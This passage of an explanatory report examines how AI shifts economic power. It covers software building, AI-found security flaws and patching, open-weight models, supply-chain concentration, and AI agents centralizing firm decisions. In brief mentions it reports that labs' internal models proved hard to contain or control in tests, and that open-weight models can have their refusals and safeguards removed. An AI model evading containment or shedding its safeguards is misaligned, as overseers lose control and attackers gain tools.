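These figures leave out software that organizations build for themselves. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 percent said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI agents. Even a customer that builds nothing may gain leverage, because a supplier has a reason to offer a lower price if it knows the customer could leave.

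National statistics don't yet show American firms shifting from buying software to building their own. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of American software investment that went to ready-made products rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent, while the share firms built themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. However, the statistics value in-house software by programmers' pay, so they would not count the extra software if a team used AI to build twice as much on the same salaries.

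### Which programmers gain

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in contributions to open-source projects in Python, a common programming language, and that experienced programmers received nearly all of the gain. If AI had mostly helped beginners, it would have reduced the power of companies that can hire experts. The study used software trained to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions. By the end of 2024, AI was writing 29 to 30 percent of new Python functions by programmers in the United States, more than in any of the other five countries studied.

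Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers. Both findings can hold, because someone who rarely posts code on GitHub may still have years of experience. Demirer's data also run to 2026 and cover agents that did not exist in 2024. Experience probably helps a programmer notice when AI code is wrong, and that skill becomes more valuable as programmers write less code themselves and check more of it. If so, a large company with many senior engineers gains more from the same subscription than a startup run by recent graduates. But an experienced engineer can also leave the company and build much more alone than before.

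### What a copy leaves out

AI makes it cheaper for a rival to build a copy of a popular shopping app, but even an exact copy could have no shoppers or sellers. Each group goes where the other already is, so neither has much reason to move first.

Customers also stay with products they know. Malo and colleagues compared installations through Homebrew, an optional service for installing software on Macs. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had only 2.4 percent as many installations as Notion. Bruno, an alternative to the programming tool Postman, had 54 percent as many as Postman, so incumbents can lose share. But Bruno began before ChatGPT, and Postman's own installations rose too. Programmers may also find it easier than most people to judge an unfamiliar tool.

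Data can protect an incumbent even if rivals know exactly how its software works. An insurer's pricing program depends on decades of claims data, which a new insurer with the same code would lack. Data can also strengthen a customer's position against a software supplier. A hospital that knows its own procedures and holds its own records can tell an AI what to build, and can check the result better than an outside company could.

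Trust in a software supplier matters most when mistakes are expensive. A company that buys payroll software expects someone to answer the phone when salaries don't arrive, and to update the program when tax rules change. Developers of new alternatives may struggle to promise this. In a small sample that Malo and colleagues examined, alternatives from before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors and newer ones had a median of 4, though the older projects had had more time to attract people.

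AI may make it harder for open-source projects to keep contributors. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that many of the people who maintain these projects benefit when users engage with the project directly. If an AI agent picks and installs the code, the user may never learn who wrote it. If maintainers then gave up, small companies would be hurt because they rely on free components that they could not afford to write. A large company could pay its own staff to take over the components it needs.

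Some of the power that software companies lose may go to AI companies. According to Malo and colleagues, 16.5 million public changes on GitHub credited an AI tool in September 2026, and 87 percent of those credited Anthropic's Claude Code. Crediting is optional, and some tools do it more often than others, so Claude Code's true share of AI-assisted changes could be much lower. Still, small firms that build their own software are less independent than they appear if they all need the same AI company to change it.

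### A head start for selected defenders

Software often contains flaws that let outsiders see or change things they shouldn't. An AI that understands code well can help a company find and fix these flaws, but it can also help a criminal or a spy agency find them first and use them.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The program, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

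Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, and exploiting it means using that mistake to break in. Better exploitation clearly helps attackers. It also helps defenders somewhat, because they can learn which of many suspected flaws are dangerous and fix those first. But if Mythos was not much better at finding flaws, organizations without it may have missed fewer flaws than the publicity suggested.

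Limited access favors the chosen organizations because they can test and repair their systems before attackers have equally capable tools. Some of the benefit spreads to others. For example, when the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a clinic that uses patient-records software from a small local firm gets no such help with that software unless the firm is given access too. Anthropic gained a kind of power that usually belongs to governments, because it decided whose systems got protection early.

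Releasing the model to everyone at once would have given small organizations the same access as everyone else, but many of them have nobody who could have used it to search for flaws. Criminals would also have received it on the same day. Giving the makers of common software early access probably protected more people, but it let a private company choose which defenders got the model first.

The restriction did not last long. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards can disadvantage small defenders, because a request to find weaknesses in one's own website may look much like a request to attack someone else's. A large bank can prove who it is and negotiate special access, but a school's only computer technician may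 get the weaker model.

### Why small organizations patch late

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers could have fixed flaws that the ledger didn't yet show as fixed. Even so, volunteer maintainers cannot keep up with a constant stream of AI reports, much as code reviewers can't keep up with AI-written code.

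Large suppliers can fix far more. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft repaired over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Its customers then have to install the fixes. A bank has staff who test updates on spare machines and know which systems to protect first, while a dental practice may have a contractor who visits once a month, and may put off an update that could stop its X-ray software from working.

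Slow patching becomes more dangerous if AI makes attackers faster. In a made-up example, a bank installs a patch 5 days after its release and a dental practice takes 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to start using the flaw that the patch fixes, the bank is never exposed and the practice is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the bank is exposed for 2 days and the practice for 57.

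Most flaws never lead to an attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. An organization that knows which flaws are in that 1.4 percent can ignore most of the rest, but identifying them takes expertise that small organizations usually lack.

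Automatic updates solve much of this problem for phones, browsers and standard office software, because the supplier installs the fix without waiting for the customer. They also give small organizations a reason to stay with a few large suppliers. A shop that replaces its subscription with a program written by AI saves money and no longer has to accept the supplier's terms. But when someone finds a flaw in that program, no supplier will send a patch, and the shop may never hear about the flaw.

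## Open-weight models and control of supply

Small firms that write their own software with AI can avoid depending on a single AI company by using an open-weight model, which they can run on machines they own or rent.

Closed models can become unavailable within days of their release. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. A better contract would not have protected a foreign business that relied on Fable, because Anthropic has to obey the US government.

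### What a download gives and what it leaves out

Requests to a closed model go to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can store them, refuse them or answer them with a changed version of the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and keep their requests there. A law firm can therefore use the model on its clients' secrets, and a police force can use it without telling outsiders whom it is watching.

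The parameters stay the same until their owner changes them, so a researcher can ask the model the same political question a year later and know that nobody has altered it. The owner can also train it further, to write letters the way a particular hospital does, to persuade better (as with the small models in the British experiments) or to stop refusing certain requests. If the publisher goes bankrupt or changes its terms, existing copies keep working. A license may forbid some uses, but the publisher usually can't see whether anyone obeys it. If the Pentagon, which fell out with Anthropic over what it could use Claude for, ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier would be monitoring how it used the model.

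Downloading a model's weights does not give outsiders what they need to make the model themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases, none of which comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Without it, outsiders can modify a model but can't rebuild it or check what it learned from. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, points, however, to a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code as well as the weights.

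Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to find the compute to run it and has no claim on the next version, which the publisher may keep closed.

### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of fast memory, dozens of times as much as a typical laptop has. Eight data-center chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold it and leave room for users' conversations.

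Chip prices vary and change quickly, so the table below uses assumed round numbers. Suppose one chip rents for $5 an hour and a machine with eight of them produces up to 5,000 tokens a second. The machine then costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose also that hosting companies, which run the same model for many customers at once, charge $4 per million tokens.

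| | Tokens per day | Separate machines, per year | Hosting company, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50,000 | $350,000 (1 machine) | $73 |
| Town with 2,000 employees | 100 million | $350,000 (1 machine) | $146,000 |
| Firm with 100,000 employees and many agents | 20 billion | $21 million (60 machines) | $29 million |

A separate machine is cheaper than a hosting company only if it is busy more than about 56 percent of the time. The firm's machine is that busy because its agents work through the night. The town uses less than a quarter of its machine's capacity, so it pays about $204,000 a year extra, or $100 per employee, to keep residents' records away from a hosting company. Higher chip prices would raise the hosting company's charges too, so how the options rank on cost depends mostly on how busy the machines are. The table leaves out the cost of the engineers who keep the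 machines running, whom the firm probably already employs and the town may not.

An individual gets little privacy at these prices, since a hosting company can read what its customers send. But several companies can host the same open model, so a dissatisfied customer can change hosts and keep the same model. Hosting open models is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

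People who want to run AI themselves can choose a much smaller model if they only need it for a narrow task. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. That model is useless for other tasks such as writing software.

### Three months behind, or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model each leading open model reached the same score on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

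The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 at its release in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average since January at four months in its June issue, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's estimate, based on METR's measurements of task length, is 4.4 months, meaning the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. A town that uses AI to draft letters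 may therefore lose little by choosing an open model, but a security team that chooses one could be working with abilities that others had half a year ago.

### China's open models

Chinese companies publish most of the best open models. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. American developers accounted for 33 percent. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and prices, so these shares barely reflect the many people who go straight to ChatGPT.

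Beijing has political reasons to support open Chinese models. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, describes their popularity as a chance to bring other countries onto Chinese AI systems, especially while there were few cheap, open American alternatives. A ministry in another country that builds its services around Kimi will train staff to use it and may later want Chinese technical help. China also leads a new Shanghai-based organization for cooperation on AI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, none of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy.

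Still, the ministry becomes harder for any foreign power to coerce. The United States could cut foreigners off from Fable overnight, but neither it nor China can cut off access to a model that already runs on the ministry's own machines, so China's main leverage is over the next version.

Beijing moved to formalize that leverage on October 16, 2026, when it published a draft that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Running a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers would be exempt. In the meantime, companies must register certain transfers. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

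Under the draft, a model would be restricted if it met any one of several conditions, including training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. The controls would not apply to the open versions of these three models because they are already public. They would apply to ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that also exceeds the size limit.

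New open releases would need a permit, but approval would be almost automatic. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says that companies could in effect export as soon as they file. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement.

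The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but could, because a government that grants permits automatically can also stop granting them. In July, officials had discussed restrictions that might cover open models as well as closed ones, according to RANE.

Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what foreign users would lose if Chinese companies stopped publishing open models. If they had stopped on December 3, users could have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the best source of new open models would have been about 12 weeks further behind. The loss would have been much larger before Amazon released Ergo on December 1. It could grow again if American companies, without Chinese rivals, had less reason to give models away.

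### Where the supply chain is narrowest

The competition to publish models takes place at one end of a long supply chain. Models run on chips, companies make chips with specialized machines, and both chips and power plants need refined minerals. Akimitsu measured how concentrated each layer was as of July 2026, using an index that American antitrust agencies also use:

Index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

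where each s is one participant's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly has an index of 10,000 and a market of four equal firms has 2,500. The American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
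| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu had no full index for AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86 percent of them. That share alone would put the index at about 7,400 or more.

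The data come from OpenRouter for models, market-research firms for cloud services and chips, and the US Geological Survey and industry bodies for minerals. Concentration rises so much from models to chip-making machines that the pattern would hold even if these figures were off by a good deal. But the OpenRouter data probably make the model layer look more competitive than it is, for the reason given above.

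The comparison with minerals is weaker because it measures models by firm and minerals by country. When Akimitsu's data on models are also grouped by country, the index is about 5,500, not far below the 6,241 for cobalt refining. Measuring by country makes sense where a government controls what companies may export. For example, China began requiring export licenses for gallium, a metal used in some chips, in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

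With such inputs, a supply cutoff is a greater danger than higher prices. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by a tenth of one percent, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all. For the minerals with reported reserves, however, Akimitsu found that deposits are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could reduce their dependence by building refineries.

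The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) is more hopeful. It draws on 36 interviews and describes nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It says that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but reports working alternatives everywhere else. It also argues that these alternatives do not need to match the most advanced models.

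The center was set up to work on decentralization and earlier published policy advice for the blockchain industry. The builders of three projects on the map also wrote the case studies of their own work. This gives the center reason to look for successes, though the systems may still work as it describes. Its conclusion and Akimitsu's can both be true, because a working alternative with one percent of a market barely changes the concentration index. That one percent may be enough for a community that no large company serves, such as speakers of a small language.

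### Whether open models restrain suppliers

An open model can limit a closed supplier's power even over customers who never download it. If Anthropic doubled its prices, some customers would move to Kimi, and the prospect of losing them gives Anthropic a reason not to. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a common index and cost 30 percent as much. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They describe a fear that models could become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits.

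David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that calling AI "open" obscures how concentrated the underlying computing and infrastructure remain. Akimitsu's figures support this. An open release adds competition where there was already the most, and every copy of Kimi still needs chips that only a few companies can make. The argument is stronger when chips are scarce, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them. If a free model leads more people to rent machines, much of what they save on the model could go to data center owners.

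A chip supplier can raise prices or refuse to sell more chips, but unlike a model supplier, it does not normally see a hospital's patient letters or decide which political questions the hospital's model will answer. Chips that the hospital already owns also keep working after a dispute with the supplier. Open weights can therefore remove a supplier's power to read the hospital's data, refuse its requests or alter its model, even if suppliers keep most of their power over price and growth. A hospital that rents its machines is less secure because the provider can end the contract, but it can take the same model to another provider.

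Even this partial check depends on companies such as Moonshot and Amazon continuing to publish models that are expensive to train, which they have no obligation to do. If the best publishers stopped, the remaining open models would fall behind and closed suppliers could raise prices again.

### Attackers keep their copies too

A company that keeps its model's weights private can close the account of a customer it catches planning a cyberattack. If the weights are open, attackers can remove the model's safeguards, and the publisher can't take the model back. The law firm Baker McKenzie weighs this risk against a benefit of open models, which are generally easier for outsiders to inspect and audit.

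By July 2026, according to RANE, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations only three months earlier. Epoch AI's cyber index, which covers more than finding flaws, puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Both assessments can be right, because Mythos stood out mainly for its ability to exploit flaws.

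Intelligence services and large criminal groups may already have capable tools, so open releases probably add most to the power of smaller attackers. This spreads power, but it harms victims such as hospitals whose records the attackers lock.

Small defenders gain as well. A school's computer technician can use an open model to search the school's systems for flaws without first proving to an American company that the request is honest. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders also have months to find flaws with closed models before open models let everyone look for them. But this helps only if people write and install fixes in that time, which many have been slow to do. A publisher can delay a release if it thinks defenders need longer, but after the release it can only warn them.

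China's draft is stricter about this danger than about large models in general. It would ban exports of technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. A general model may be good at both without being built for either, so regulators would have to decide when ordinary coding ability counts as controlled technology.

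### Models that stay inside the lab

All these lags compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models internal. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

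Suppose a lab uses a model privately for six months before the public gets anything as good. An open model that is three months behind the public closed models is then nine months behind the lab. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the public closed models can complete tasks nearly twice as long as the open model can, and the lab's private model can complete tasks more than five times as long.

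If labs stopped releasing new models, open models might catch up with the best public ones within months. They would then be the best AI most people could get, which would make them more valuable. The measured lag would fall to zero, but the labs' unreleased models could keep getting further ahead of them. Open developers might also slow down if they had been training on answers from closed models they could no longer use.

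Competition from open models would restrain a lab less if it kept its best model for its own use. Customers can respond to a price increase by switching to an open model such as Kimi, but they have no such leverage over a lab that isn't selling them its best model. The lab could instead earn money or influence by using that model to write software, do research or look for flaws in other organizations' systems.

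How much this matters depends on what the open model is used for. A tax notice translated by Kimi is just as readable even if a lab in San Francisco has a model that translates better. But a company competing with that lab, or a government defending its networks against others who might obtain the lab's model, needs to know how far behind it is, and it can't learn that from public test scores.

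## AI agents that replace workers and managers

Employees and local managers have some power over their employers because they know things their superiors don't and replacing them takes time. An AI agent that can do a day's work may weaken both advantages. The same agent can also work for someone who has no staff, which makes it easier for that person to work without an employer.

### Hayek's case for local decisions

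In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could get that information. A freight agent knows which truck is about to make a half-empty trip, and a warehouse worker knows which stock is left over. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, hard to put into words and soon out of date. Planners would therefore have to leave many decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot" (quoted in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*). Prices would coordinate those decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

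The headquarters of a large company has a smaller version of the planning board's problem. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, headquarters lacks the knowledge that its local managers have, and even with it, nobody there could think through all of it in time. They cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second, about as much as one short word.

They argue that AI lowers both obstacles. A model can learn from sales records, vehicle sensors or transcripts of skilled employees at work, and pick up habits that nobody wrote down. It can also take in hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in much larger databases.

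*Would AI-enabled communism work?*, a 2023 Khaleej Times column by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is more skeptical. Hayek meant knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", which implies that even an all-powerful language model could not capture it. But language models learn from conversations and documents as well as statistics, so they can capture some knowledge that a planner in 1945 could not. Knowledge that nobody records, such as a shopkeeper's hunch that a regular customer is about to move away, is still out of their reach.

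### How much headquarters can handle

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of two cafes, described earlier, covers the case where local knowledge becomes data that headquarters can copy. They extend it to N cafes, of which headquarters can handle only K. Central ownership then produces more than local ownership whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

As before, λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the ordinary return that the manager could get alone. When there are two cafes and headquarters can handle both, the condition is again λ > 1 + 3α.

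The formula comes from comparing how much managers gain by working harder. In the model, a manager's pay depends on what their effort would add in three situations: with the whole chain, with only headquarters, and alone. For a chain of ten cafes, these situations have weights of about 9, 41 and 50 percent.

The 9 percent is the same whoever owns the cafes. If the managers own them and α is 0.9, the other two situations give each manager a reward of 0.41 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.86 for every unit of ordinary return, or 8.6 for all ten cafes. If headquarters owns them, a manager who leaves has no cafe to run, so the 50 percent is worth nothing. But the 41 percent is multiplied by λ, and it counts only in the cafes headquarters can handle. With λ at 2.5, the total is 5.1 if headquarters can handle five cafes and 10.2 if it can handle all ten.

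The table shows how large λ has to be for central ownership to win in a chain of ten.

| Cafes headquarters can handle | α = 0 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

When headquarters can handle five cafes run by very capable managers, central ownership needs a coordination gain of 4.2 to be the more productive arrangement, so a gain of 2.5 is too small. The threshold falls to 2.1 if headquarters can handle all ten, and 2.5 is then enough. AI can therefore make central ownership more productive just by letting headquarters keep track of more cafes, without any change to the cafes or their managers.

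This condition, like the one for two cafes, is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out part of the extra effort headquarters makes when it owns everything.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that managers can work with headquarters or alone, but never directly with each other, so all the gains from coordination have to pass through headquarters. If ten cafe owners could use AI to buy their coffee together and share forecasts, they might get much of the coordination gain λ without giving up their cafes.

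### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples are two American retailers. One of them, Mrs. Fields Cookies, used a system in the 1980s that took planning away from store managers. The system even decided whether a store should call in extra staff, based on forecasts of customer traffic.

In 1987 Walmart connected all its stores to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through the country's then-largest private satellite network, so headquarters could see what each store was selling. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating each store's restocking orders and sharing sales data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville, rather than store managers, chose what each store would stock and negotiated with manufacturers. Local managers' knowledge of what their towns liked became less useful once the sales data showed it too.

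Retailing also became more concentrated. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. According to research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, most of the rise after 1990 came from chains opening in more places. A town may therefore have as many stores as before, but owned by fewer companies.

This evidence shows that companies can use information technology to take decisions away from local managers and still grow. Nearly all of it predates modern AI, so we can learn little from it about AI agents. The concentration figures also reflect highways, cheap imports and mergers. The only example with a modern AI agent in charge is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop lost money, and some of the model's choices were very bad. Agents have improved a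 great deal since then.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralization.

Rare cases provide little data to learn from. A radiologist may recognize a disease after seeing a few examples, while a model may need many more. Mistakes on rare cases are also often the most dangerous.

Decisions that can't wait for a distant controller have to be made locally, but this doesn't necessarily spread out power. A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself, but this gives it no power over NASA. Similarly, if a chain puts a copy of the same agent in each of its stores, the agents may make decisions for each store without any local person gaining a say.

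Laws and public preferences can keep people in charge even where AI would do as well. Privacy rules may stop a company from pooling its data, licensing rules may require a human pilot or doctor, and many people would want a human judge to pass sentence. Unlike the first two forces, laws and preferences don't weaken automatically as AI improves.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb objects that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the local owner often follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage inventory without belonging to a chain.

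In the model, giving local managers better AI would raise α. For a chain of ten that headquarters can handle completely, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the coordination gain above which central ownership is sure to win from 1.6 to 2.1, so a gain of 2 would no longer be enough to guarantee it. But α cannot exceed 1, so this threshold cannot exceed 2.2. If coordination is worth more than that, as it might be for an airline's routes, better AI for local managers would not make local ownership more productive than central ownership. Goldfarb's objection could be decisive where coordination is worth less, as it might be for restaurants.

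### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) examines how AI agents that join the workforce affect ordinary workers and experts. It builds on Garicano's model, in which workers solve common problems and pass rare ones up to experts.

In their version, people have different amounts of knowledge, from 0 to 1. Someone at 0.6 can solve the easiest 60 percent of problems. Less knowledgeable people become workers, and more knowledgeable people become experts who help them. Firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. An agent that works alone can do a worker's job or an expert's, while one that only assists can do no more than answer workers' questions.

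The table gives results for their example, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and answering a question takes half as long as attempting a job. Someone who could solve every problem would earn an income of 1 working alone.

| | Income of the least knowledgeable person | Income of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI (0.425), works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
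| Basic AI (0.425), only assists | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI (0.85), works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI (0.85), only assists | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable people by competing for their jobs and drawing the best experts away from helping them. Those experts do very well. The top expert can supervise about 3.5 AI workers, each of which costs 0.425 to rent and produces 1 with the expert's help, so the expert earns 3.5 × 0.575 ≈ 2.

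If the same AI only assists, it can't take anyone's job, but top experts still lose because workers can ask the AI many questions they would otherwise ask a human expert. Workers keep nearly all the benefit, because the model assumes more computing power than people can use for assistance, so the price of renting it falls to zero.

Total output is always higher when AI can work alone, but part of that output goes to whoever owns the computing power. A law requiring a human to carry out every job would therefore make the economy smaller but leave workers with more of it. In practice, computing power is scarce and expensive, so its owners would probably earn something with or without such a law.

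If AI that works alone knew as much as the most knowledgeable person, that person's income in the example would fall from 1.58 to 1.00, because firms could rent equally knowledgeable AI for that price. In 2026, agents can already work for hours without help in some fields, so the results for AI that works alone are becoming the more relevant ones.

These results assume that everyone's knowledge can be ranked on a single scale, so that the more knowledgeable party can solve everything the other can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. Suppose an AI can solve 60 problems out of 100, and a person working alone can solve only 50, but these include 30 of the 40 that the AI can't solve. If the AI tries every problem first and passes on its failures, the person solves three-quarters of the problems they receive. In the model, such a person's pay equals the chance of solving a problem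 after the AI has failed. Workers can therefore keep their bargaining power against an AI that is better overall, as long as they are good at solving the problems it can't.

### Learning from the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied AI that only assists workers. The study followed 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software. In late 2020 and early 2021, the software company gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. During each chat, the tool suggested replies that the worker could edit or ignore.

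With the tool, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled ones solved 30 percent more. After two months on the job, workers with the tool did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Managers decided who got the tool first, which could have exaggerated the effect if they chose their strongest staff. But the researchers compared each worker's results before and after getting the tool, and a small randomized trial gave similar results. When the tool broke down, workers still did better than they had before getting it, so they had learned something.

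Much of what the workers learned came from their most skilled colleagues. The tool's developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. The tool could then pass on habits that the top performers might not have been able to explain, such as when to ask one more question before offering a solution. This is a clear case of the process Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, in which a company becomes able to copy knowledge that only an employee had.

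The company gained leverage over both top performers and newcomers. Top performers who quit no longer take all of their skill with them. Newcomers become competent sooner, which makes each of them easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether the company used this leverage, because they had no data on pay or hiring. They calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours. Managers thought that bonuses had probably risen, but added that companies often raise their targets when too many workers meet them.

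Supervisors may lose some influence too. Customers were less likely to ask for a manager when the worker had the tool, and newcomers who get advice from software need less coaching.

The best workers can still solve problems the tool has never seen. But over time they followed its suggestions more closely, even though this made their chats slightly worse. If they stop looking for their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. The researchers suggest that companies may need to pay workers for the training data they produce.

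A single worker has little chance of winning payment for chats used to train AI, since one person's chats add little to a large collection. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people whose information trains AI should bargain over it together, and that governments should make clear this would not break competition law. The proposal would work better for journalists and researchers, who can hold back their next article, than for support workers, whose employer already has their chats.

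### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI helps beginners most, companies might be expected to hire more of them. American companies seem to be doing the opposite.

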